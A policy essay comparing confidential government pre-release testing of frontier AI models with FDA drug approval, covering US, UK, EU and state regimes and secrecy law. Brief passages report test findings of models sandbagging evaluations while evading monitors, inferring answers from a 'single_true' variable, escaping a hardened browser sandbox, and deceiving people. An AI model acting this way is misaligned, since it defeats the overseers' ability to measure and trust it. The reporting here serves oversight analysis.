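# Confidential Pre-Deployment Review of AI Models: Secrecy, Safety Decisions and Accountability

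## What confidential pre-deployment review is, and why drug regulation is the comparison

In confidential pre-deployment review, a government body, or an outside body acting for one, tests or examines an AI model before its general release, under terms that restrict who may see the data and findings. The best-known reviewers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that became CAISSI in 2026. Both work on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Neither grants licences. Drug regulators have handled confidential company data for decades, which is one reason people debating AI review often compare it to drug review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it.

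### One model on its way to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran most of the evaluations (structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves) in-house. Training produces many snapshots of a model, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and Anthropic decides which ones outsiders can examine. One outside contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic says that it uses external testers' input in its launch decisions.

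Government testers would normally get involved at this stage. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations, internal security information and data from the classifiers that filter dangerous requests. But people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still collaborates closely with the company. AISI can also find faults in a released model, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

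At release the public got a system card of some 200 pages, which contained only what Anthropic chose to include. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, it was explicit that it had withheld some information. The safeguards section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which has further details that OpenAI thought unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. The company's safety advisers and the leadership who cleared Astra for launch drew on the internal version. OpenAI then amended the public card on three dates in September, once to correct health-test scores from a misconfigured run.

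### Four things that may be secret

People use "secret" loosely in discussions of pre-deployment review. It can refer to the model, the test methods, the findings or the rules for acting on those findings.

Models are kept secret for security. A trained model is in effect a file of numbers, called its weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, points out that a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying the enormous cost of training it. Outside testers have mostly worked through an interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, objects that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Testers working through an interface can learn what a model does when asked, but much less about what the company's own staff and agents are doing with it.

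An AI model may well have seen a test in its training data, a problem that drug trials don't have. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the result. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI also built an internal set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. The risk of prior exposure is a legitimate reason to keep tests private, though outsiders then cannot criticise them.

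A developer can publish a finding in outline and keep the details secret. OpenAI disclosed that Astra took 29 hours to break out of one build of a hardened browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It withheld the browser's name, the configuration and the mechanics of the exploit because some systems might remain unpatched. Few people would object to that. Secrecy is harder to justify for findings that would embarrass a developer without helping an attacker, and outsiders can't tell how many of those exist.

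A review also needs rules for acting on a finding, including which result would hold up a release and who decides. OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, then judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Under Executive Order 14409, the US order of June 2026 on frontier AI, the threshold that brings a model into the federal scheme is classified. Outsiders can learn something from a decision based on confidential data if the standard is public. They know, for example, that an approved drug has at least met a known standard. If the standard is secret too, they learn only that a review took place.

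### How a drug gets approved

Disasters shaped American drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid version of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* retells the episode as a warning about AI. Congress responded to the deaths in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, though it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. The amendments of 1962, passed after the thalidomide disaster, extended the deadline to 180 days and introduced clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety.

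Today a company tests a promising compound on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients, eventually thousands of them. Every drug under study in the United States needs the FDA's investigational status, so the agency knows that the trials exist and sees results on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits an application with extensive experimental results and manufacturing data. A team of FDA experts has 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug, with wide latitude to investigate what the company reports. After approval, the agency can still demand further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

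Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step. The testing and the veto depend on each other. They also change what firms do long before any decision. The regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it would choose to. And because drug profits come disproportionately from new products, a company has reason to behave well now to help win approval for future products.

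None of this works perfectly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the follow-up studies that companies had promised on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments.

### The "FDA for AI"

Those incentives are much of what reformers wanted to borrow from drug regulation. At congressional hearings in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, spoke in favour of licensing. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* includes a January 2022 poll showing 52% public support for a regulator that would pre-approve certain AI systems.

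*Certified Safe* makes the fullest version of the case. It argues that developers know far more about their models than any government does, and that a regulator with a veto can get them to share that knowledge. Only a few models pass a high threshold of computing power, so the regulator could examine each one properly. Training and release are also distinct stages, which makes it natural to add a review between them. The detailed scheme follows aircraft certification more than drug approval, with a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" granting permission before training as well as before release. *Certified Safe* treats the protection of proprietary information as a condition of the scheme's success. It cites the aviation regulator as a precedent, since public-records rules there shield design data and applicants' designs are not regularly stolen.

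The AI Now Institute (2024) made a different argument, valuing the FDA model for the information it produces as well as for product safety. This argument is harder to reconcile with confidentiality, because if the point of approval is to make companies generate evidence, it matters a good deal whether anyone besides the regulator sees it.

On 4 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models would reach the public once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted by the blog stephenvantran (2026). The Center for Data Innovation opposed the idea in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), and the Cato Institute (2026) warned that an AI equivalent of the FDA would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved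 AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the order President Trump signed on 2 June expressly did not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. The government wants early access to models, as the FDA does to drugs, but it has no power to refuse their release.

### Where the comparison is weak

Carpenter, a Harvard scholar who has written a history of the FDA, and his co-author Ezell doubt that drug regulation is a good fit for AI. Their first doubt is about what a regulator would be approving. A drug is a molecule, and pharmacies sell the same one that was tested in the trial. Developers and customers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or alter its filters, and each change may alter the risk. Anthropic's September release was a single set of weights with two levels of safeguards, sold as Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1, with looser restrictions, for vetted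 users. It is unclear whether a regulator should count that as one product or two. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A failed model also poses risks that an abandoned drug does not, because someone can steal it or use it inside the company even if it is never released.

A general-purpose model's uses are also less defined than a drug's. A drug treats particular patients for particular conditions, and reviewers know where to look for harm, starting with the liver. Trials are large enough to measure how often many harms occur. A general-purpose model has no set list of uses, and some of the harms people fear most from it have never happened, so reviewers have no rate to estimate. Carpenter and Ezell think this mismatch is perhaps the greatest obstacle of all.

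AI testers also lack agreed endpoints, the outcomes that a drug trial sets out to measure. Tests can quickly stop being useful, and OpenAI retired several with Astra because models had saturated them. It acknowledged that thresholds for three new biology tests were difficult to set, and chose provisional figures with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of the retired tests asked the model to pick out proteins that bind to a target, without telling it that each set of five contained exactly one such protein. Some checkpoints inferred this from a variable whose name included "single_true". Anthropic classed its test of influence campaigns as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

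Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently because someone is testing it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The contrast in endpoints is easy to overstate, because in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth in place of survival. Researchers still argue over whether it should.

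For a study of secrecy, the most important difference is that drug review is compulsory, while most AI review is voluntary. No company can lawfully sell a new drug in the United States without showing the FDA its trials. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the US framework for testing models' hacking ability invites developers to take part. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise does not seek to mandate requirements. Confidentiality in drug regulation keeps information held by the regulator from the public. AI developers can also withhold information from the regulator, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

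Governments can also stop a model by other means. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an emergency US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from those two models, after which Anthropic shut them down for every user. That power lets the government stop a product on national-security grounds, but it does not specify evidence that a company must supply first. Compulsory testing would not close the gap by itself either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluation and found that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

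The useful comparison is narrower than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests. The drug record gives little guidance on which tests a model should face, or how far to believe a good score. It is far more useful on what companies report when they control the data, how reviewers cope with deadlines, and what changes when outsiders finally see the files, because these depend more on incentives than on chemistry. The comparison's weaknesses may also not be permanent. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible for AI, and American drug regulation itself began in 1906 without a veto over most medicines.

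### Three hypotheses about what confidential submission does

The hopeful hypothesis is that confidential submission improves safety decisions because reviewers see premarket data, the evidence a company supplies before release, that the company would never publish, and find problems in it. Evidence for this would be a delay, a restriction or a repaired safeguard that traces back to a reviewer's finding and would not have happened otherwise. That last condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks in which the company held back parts of Astra's development and release, but it attributes the delay to OpenAI's own framework, so the delay alone is not evidence that government review improves safety decisions. Anthropic's changes to its defences after earlier government testing, which Ticong describes, are closer to the evidence needed. The hypothesis also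 requires that companies disclose more confidentially than they would publicly. A long run of reviews after which nothing changed would be strong evidence against it.

A more cynical reading is that submitting a model for review mainly shifts liability away from the developer. A developer that has shown its model to the government can later tell a court that it took care, or that officials knew the risk and did not object. Evidence for this reading would include judges or legislatures treating review as a defence, federal law displacing state law, including state lawsuits over injuries (preemption), and cases in which confidentiality kept test results from the people suing. If courts give little weight to voluntary testing, the hypothesis fails, even if companies submitted their models hoping for legal protection.

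Submission may also produce public trust. Surveys and experiments can show whether people trust a model more once they hear that a government has tested it, but a rise would not show that the trust is warranted. It would be more useful to know whether trust follows the results, falling when a review goes badly, but people can hardly respond to results they never see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related complaint that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs wholly on "institutional faith".

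All of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different behaviour. A developer that wants better decisions should want reviewers to start early, test the model without its safeguards, and leave time to fix what they find. A developer that wants legal protection or a good reputation only needs to be able to say that a review happened. Early and deep access is therefore modest evidence that review serves safety, and a quick look at a finished product is modest evidence that it doesn't, though sometimes a review is short just because the company is in a hurry.

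## Who tests AI models before release and what they may do with the results

A company about to release a frontier model may deal with two federal testing schemes in the United States, a British institute, the European Commission, and officials in California and New York. Their powers are badly matched to their access. American and British testers can get the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards removed, but no scheme lets them block a release. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but it normally receives the developer's report around launch. The two states mostly want documents the public can read.

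### CAISI's agreements with developers

Government testing in the United States began with two memoranda of understanding, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI, which the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced on 29 August 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, described the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

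Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that the memoranda were not legally binding. A company could withhold a model or ignore the suggestions without breaking any law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements made no provision for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

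CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, filling some of the gaps in coverage. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the best public description of what CAISI receives. It says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

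Testers need access to a model without its safeguards to learn how much damage it could do. If a tester asks a finished model for help breaking into a power company's network and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have done the job. Someone who later steals the weights or finds a way around the safeguard will be able to use whatever ability the model has. Testers also need the release version, which is the only one outsiders can buy access to, to learn how hard the safeguard is to get around.

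CAISI can run its own tests on a model, while FDA staff mostly judge a drug from the company's own trials. But the FDA specifies what a drug application must contain, whereas NIST mentions only "information-sharing" and doesn't list any documents that a developer has to hand over. Without the developer's files, testers can miss what the company already knows about its model.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. The agreements therefore produced real work, but it is hard to conclude much more from the total. NIST gave it just after describing testing both before and after release, so it may include both. NIST did not break the total down by developer, and 40 evaluations could be of 40 models or several rounds on far fewer. It also did not say how many evaluations found a serious problem, or how many were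 followed by a change at the company.

Evaluators from across the government, not all of them safety specialists, may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding of international AI competition among the purposes of the agreements. So a developer that submits a model to CAISI is also informing officials who want to know how far ahead of China it is. That is a good reason for a government to test models, but it doesn't depend on the tests making models safer.

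CAISI has no power to delay a release. It can share its findings with the developer and other agencies. CAISI and, presumably, the developer decide what it tells the public. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the centre's current full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre has recently stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

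### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second federal review scheme alongside CAISI's. The White House's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with cyber defence. Section 3, on the review of models, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review.

Section 3(a) orders a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the design. The director of the NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, then decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order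 does not mention CAISI, which had by then done those 40-odd evaluations.

The law firm Ropes & Gray was surprised that the NSA, an intelligence agency, now has the lead role in assessing commercial AI instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet them, and outsiders don't get the usual chance to comment on a federal standard. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Still, the NSA presumably knows more about offensive hacking than any civilian agency does, and an adversary might learn from a public threshold which attacks the government worries about most.

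The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could give dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security, which means protecting systems against outside threats.

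Under Section 3(b), developers that join may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they may give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that get the model before the public does, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The model might therefore reach the public some time after the 30 days end, although people often describe the arrangement as a 30-day review before public release.

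Thirty days is also a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could give the NSA a model for only three days and still comply. The Congressional Research Service says possible gaps in the scheme include reviews too short to find the risks, developers declining to take part, and a narrow definition of covered models. FDA reviewers get months and must reach a decision by the end of that time, whereas section 3 requires no decision or report when the review period ends.

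The access is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, and to limits on use and disclosure. These clauses protect the developer from the government but leave the actual terms to negotiation, and Ropes & Gray advises companies to scrutinise them before opting in. The Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It also warns that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

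The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public or Congress anything. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A citizen therefore could not use the order to demand a finding, and a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its agreement or another law.

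Under section 3(b)(iii), developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access for these partners may be the most useful part of the scheme. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a hospital or water utility that gets it a month before everyone else can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems. That makes people safer even if the government's testers find nothing wrong with the model and the release date doesn't change. But Ropes & Gray notes that early access is also commercially valuable, and the Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for who qualifies.

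Section 3(c) rules out reading "this section" as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It leaves the government's existing powers in place, so it does not guarantee that the government will not hold up a model. Within the month, officials had restricted two companies' models. The export-control directive against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came in mid-June. At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Gao (高, 2026) describes both episodes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Neither restriction came through the voluntary framework, which did not exist yet.

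Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a "soft compliance" system, according to Gao. In Ji's view, the programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. In a related complaint, five Democratic senators asked the White House in a letter what standards it used to assess models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's. Ropes & Gray expects milder pressure, because joining a voluntary scheme tends to become expected once most of an industry has joined, and a company that stays out may look bad.

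It seems that the US government can delay a release but does so outside the review scheme. A drug company rejected by the FDA, by contrast, knows which standard it failed and who applied it. Anthropic, unusually for a company facing a regulator, favours mandatory testing and giving the government power to block high-risk models, according to Gao.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met with the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House to review it. However, Gao writes that the people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle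 the details.

The White House confirmed that only the attending companies would get those details, according to Gao. It had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from attendees or people they told.

Three of them told POLITICO that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The reporters add that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, so for now the exemption may not let through anything that would have worried the government. The exemption is still odd, because developers have fewer options after releasing an open model. They can add safeguards to a closed model after release, or withdraw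 it, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so only a review before release could make a difference.

It is also unclear whom a developer should contact. Gao reports that the White House had not put any single department or official in charge, and that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work jointly. NIST had announced in May that CAISI was industry's primary point of contact for testing. The two arrangements might be compatible, with CAISI testing for a wide range of risks and the NSA looking only at hacking, but no published document explains how they would fit together.

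In October the administration's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Such reports come after something has gone wrong, so they add nothing to what the government knows before release. A House bill would make some pre-deployment evaluation compulsory, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the federal scheme remained voluntary.

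### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

AISI also works by agreement. The British government set it up after the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and it has typically tested leading models before release for dangerous capabilities and ease of misuse. No British statute requires developers to hand over a model, and AISI cannot delay or forbid a launch. When it described its approach to evaluations in February 2024, the institute said that it is not a regulator, that it does not certify systems as safe, and that developers remain responsible for their release decisions.

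AISI tells the developer what it finds, which gives the company a chance to repair a safeguard before launch if testing starts early enough. Under the 2024 policy, AISI publishes some results but leaves out proprietary, sensitive or security-related details. It also keeps much of its method private so that developers cannot tune their models to the tests. Its first detailed reports on named models, written jointly with the American institute in late 2024, covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Although the testing took place before deployment, both reports came out after the models did, so a customer deciding whether to use either model on its first day could not read the results.

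Although AISI tests models by agreement with developers, it has continued to publish warnings that they are unlikely to have welcomed. Shortly before the White House meeting in August 2026, it released test results that, in Gao's account, showed leading models deceiving people and attacking systems on their own initiative to an unprecedented degree. However, developers can respond to bad news by not sending AISI their next model, and readers of its reports cannot tell whether that possibility affects what it publishes.

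In September 2026 AISI's access turned out to depend on the US government too. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and connects it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. The stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

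A senior US official gave Politico a blunter reason, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy" with every new frontier model. If that is accurate, the policy may also explain Anthropic's refusal to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, though nobody has said so publicly. The policy also fits poorly with the 2024 memoranda, under which the American institute was to give feedback together with the British one.

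The security argument for the request has some merit. If a model can find flaws in American networks, each additional organisation that holds it before those networks are repaired adds some risk of a leak. It is less clear why AISI, an arm of an allied government that had been testing such models for years, was a particular concern. Testing by one country after another also takes time, and a developer with a launch date is likely to shorten the last tester's turn. AISI could begin testing the September models only after their public release.

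The White House seems to have changed its mind within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. According to the Straits Times, President Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unsettled whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

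Drug regulators don't depend on each other in this way. A manufacturer that wants to sell a medicine in Britain needs approval from the British medicines regulator, whatever the FDA decides.

### The European Union's model reports

The European Union relies on a statute, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Training can finish well before launch, so the Commission may learn of a model long before the public does. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to newly marketed models since 2 August 2025.

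A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting the duties. Signing is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

A signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report describes the model and how the developer identified, measured and reduced its risks. It must explain why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must supply at least five examples of inputs and outputs from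 each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that it can't pick only its best transcripts. The AI Office can ask for more.

This is the regime most like a drug application, because developers submit a file with set contents to a civilian office. The AI Office is entitled to an unredacted report, except where national security law requires redactions. A US security restriction could therefore limit what an American developer may tell the AI Office.

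The timing is much less like drug regulation. A signatory must submit its report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, but it can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and files an interim report first. Officials might therefore receive the full report three weeks after Europeans start using the model. The AI Office will usually have seen the developer's general safety framework earlier, but that framework describes procedures rather than results.

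The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Access for these evaluations can be through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

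The European Commission's powers over AI models resemble the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale more than its power to approve new ones. A new drug can't be sold in the United States until the FDA approves it, whereas a model can be sold in Europe unless the Commission has grounds to intervene and does so. The threat of a recall can still influence a developer before launch, because withdrawing a model after customers have built products on it would be expensive.

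Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary of a model report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Because the developer writes the summary, a European reader without access to the full report is in much the same position as an American reading a system card.

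### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving specified kinds of harm. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

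All of that is public, except that a developer can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI told readers of the Astra system card that it had withheld some material, but under SB 53 readers don't have to rely on a company to volunteer this.

SB 53 also requires some confidential reporting to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries can cover models that may never go on sale, which most pre-release testing misses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there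 is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These filings are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated reports on the incidents.

No California official examines the model or approves its release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the act, a developer can be penalized for failing to report a danger or lying about it, but not for releasing a dangerous model after reporting the danger honestly.

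In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a standard for release, but no official would have applied it beforehand. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 removed the ban and brought most of the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

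### The regimes side by side

The table shows what each regime formally provides. For the American federal schemes, the fourth column omits export controls and informal requests, which have restricted models without involving either scheme.

| Regime | What the developer submits, and when | Who reads it | Can the reader delay or block release? | Who learns the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | The model, often with reduced safeguards, before and after release; no published minimum period | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | No | The developer and other agencies; the public only if CAISI publishes |
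| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Covered frontier models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them; voluntary | The NSA and other federal agencies | No | Developers and researchers "as appropriate"; no duty to tell the public |
| AISI (UK) | The model, by agreement, usually before release | AISI | No | The developer; the public gets selected results |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Notice of the model within two weeks of the computing threshold; a model report by launch, or up to 15 business days later | The AI Office | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission and the developer; the public gets a summary where necessary |
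| SB 53 (California) | A public report at release; confidential summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months; incident reports | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for confidential filings | No | The public gets the release report and, from 2027, anonymised incident data |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Public safety documents; incident reports within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | No | The public gets the safety documents |

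## The rules that keep submissions secret and the case for them

Officials who receive a company's confidential files usually have a legal duty to protect them and may also have a right to refuse requests from the public for copies. The duty and the right come from different laws. The FDA has applied these laws to drug applications for decades, and they now matter for AI models too.

### The duty to keep business secrets

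American drug law makes it a crime to reveal a trade-secret method or process that the FDA learned about in its reviews, with a few exceptions, such as disclosure to courts hearing cases under the same law. The Trade Secrets Act covers more kinds of business information and applies to staff at every federal agency, including CAISI and the NSA as well as the FDA. An official who discloses that information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and loses their job.

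"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a suit by the consumer group Public Citizen against the FDA, that the term covers only commercially valuable information directly tied to making a product. A drug's recipe qualifies, but its clinical trial results can only be confidential commercial information, business information that a government body holds and may or must withhold from the public. If courts drew the same line for AI, a model's weights and training methods would presumably be trade secrets, while its score on a test of hacking ability would be confidential commercial information at most.

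Before the FDA decides on a new drug, it normally won't confirm that a company has applied to sell it unless the company has already disclosed the application. The agency releases far more after approval. AI review has no approval step, so government testers never reach a comparable point at which they have to start releasing their records.

### The right to refuse a request

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. Agencies rarely have that choice in practice for business data covered by Exemption 4, because the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids officials to release it.

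Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. FOIA doesn't define "confidential". From 1974 courts mostly used a test from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, which let an agency withhold information if releasing it would make such information harder to get in future or would cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied it. To show competitive harm, a company needed some evidence that rivals could use the data against it.

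*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) removed the need for that evidence. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps every year. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because shops faced little competitive harm, and a grocers' trade association appealed. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" and held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The majority left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

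An AI developer can easily meet both conditions. It doesn't normally publish the test results it submits, and the government promises to keep them confidential. Under this reading of the exemption, a result that would merely embarrass the company qualifies as readily as one that a competitor could exploit. However, *Argus Leader* extended protection less for voluntary submissions than for compulsory ones, such as drug applications, because the appeals court in Washington had since 1992 let agencies withhold information that a company supplied voluntarily and didn't customarily release.

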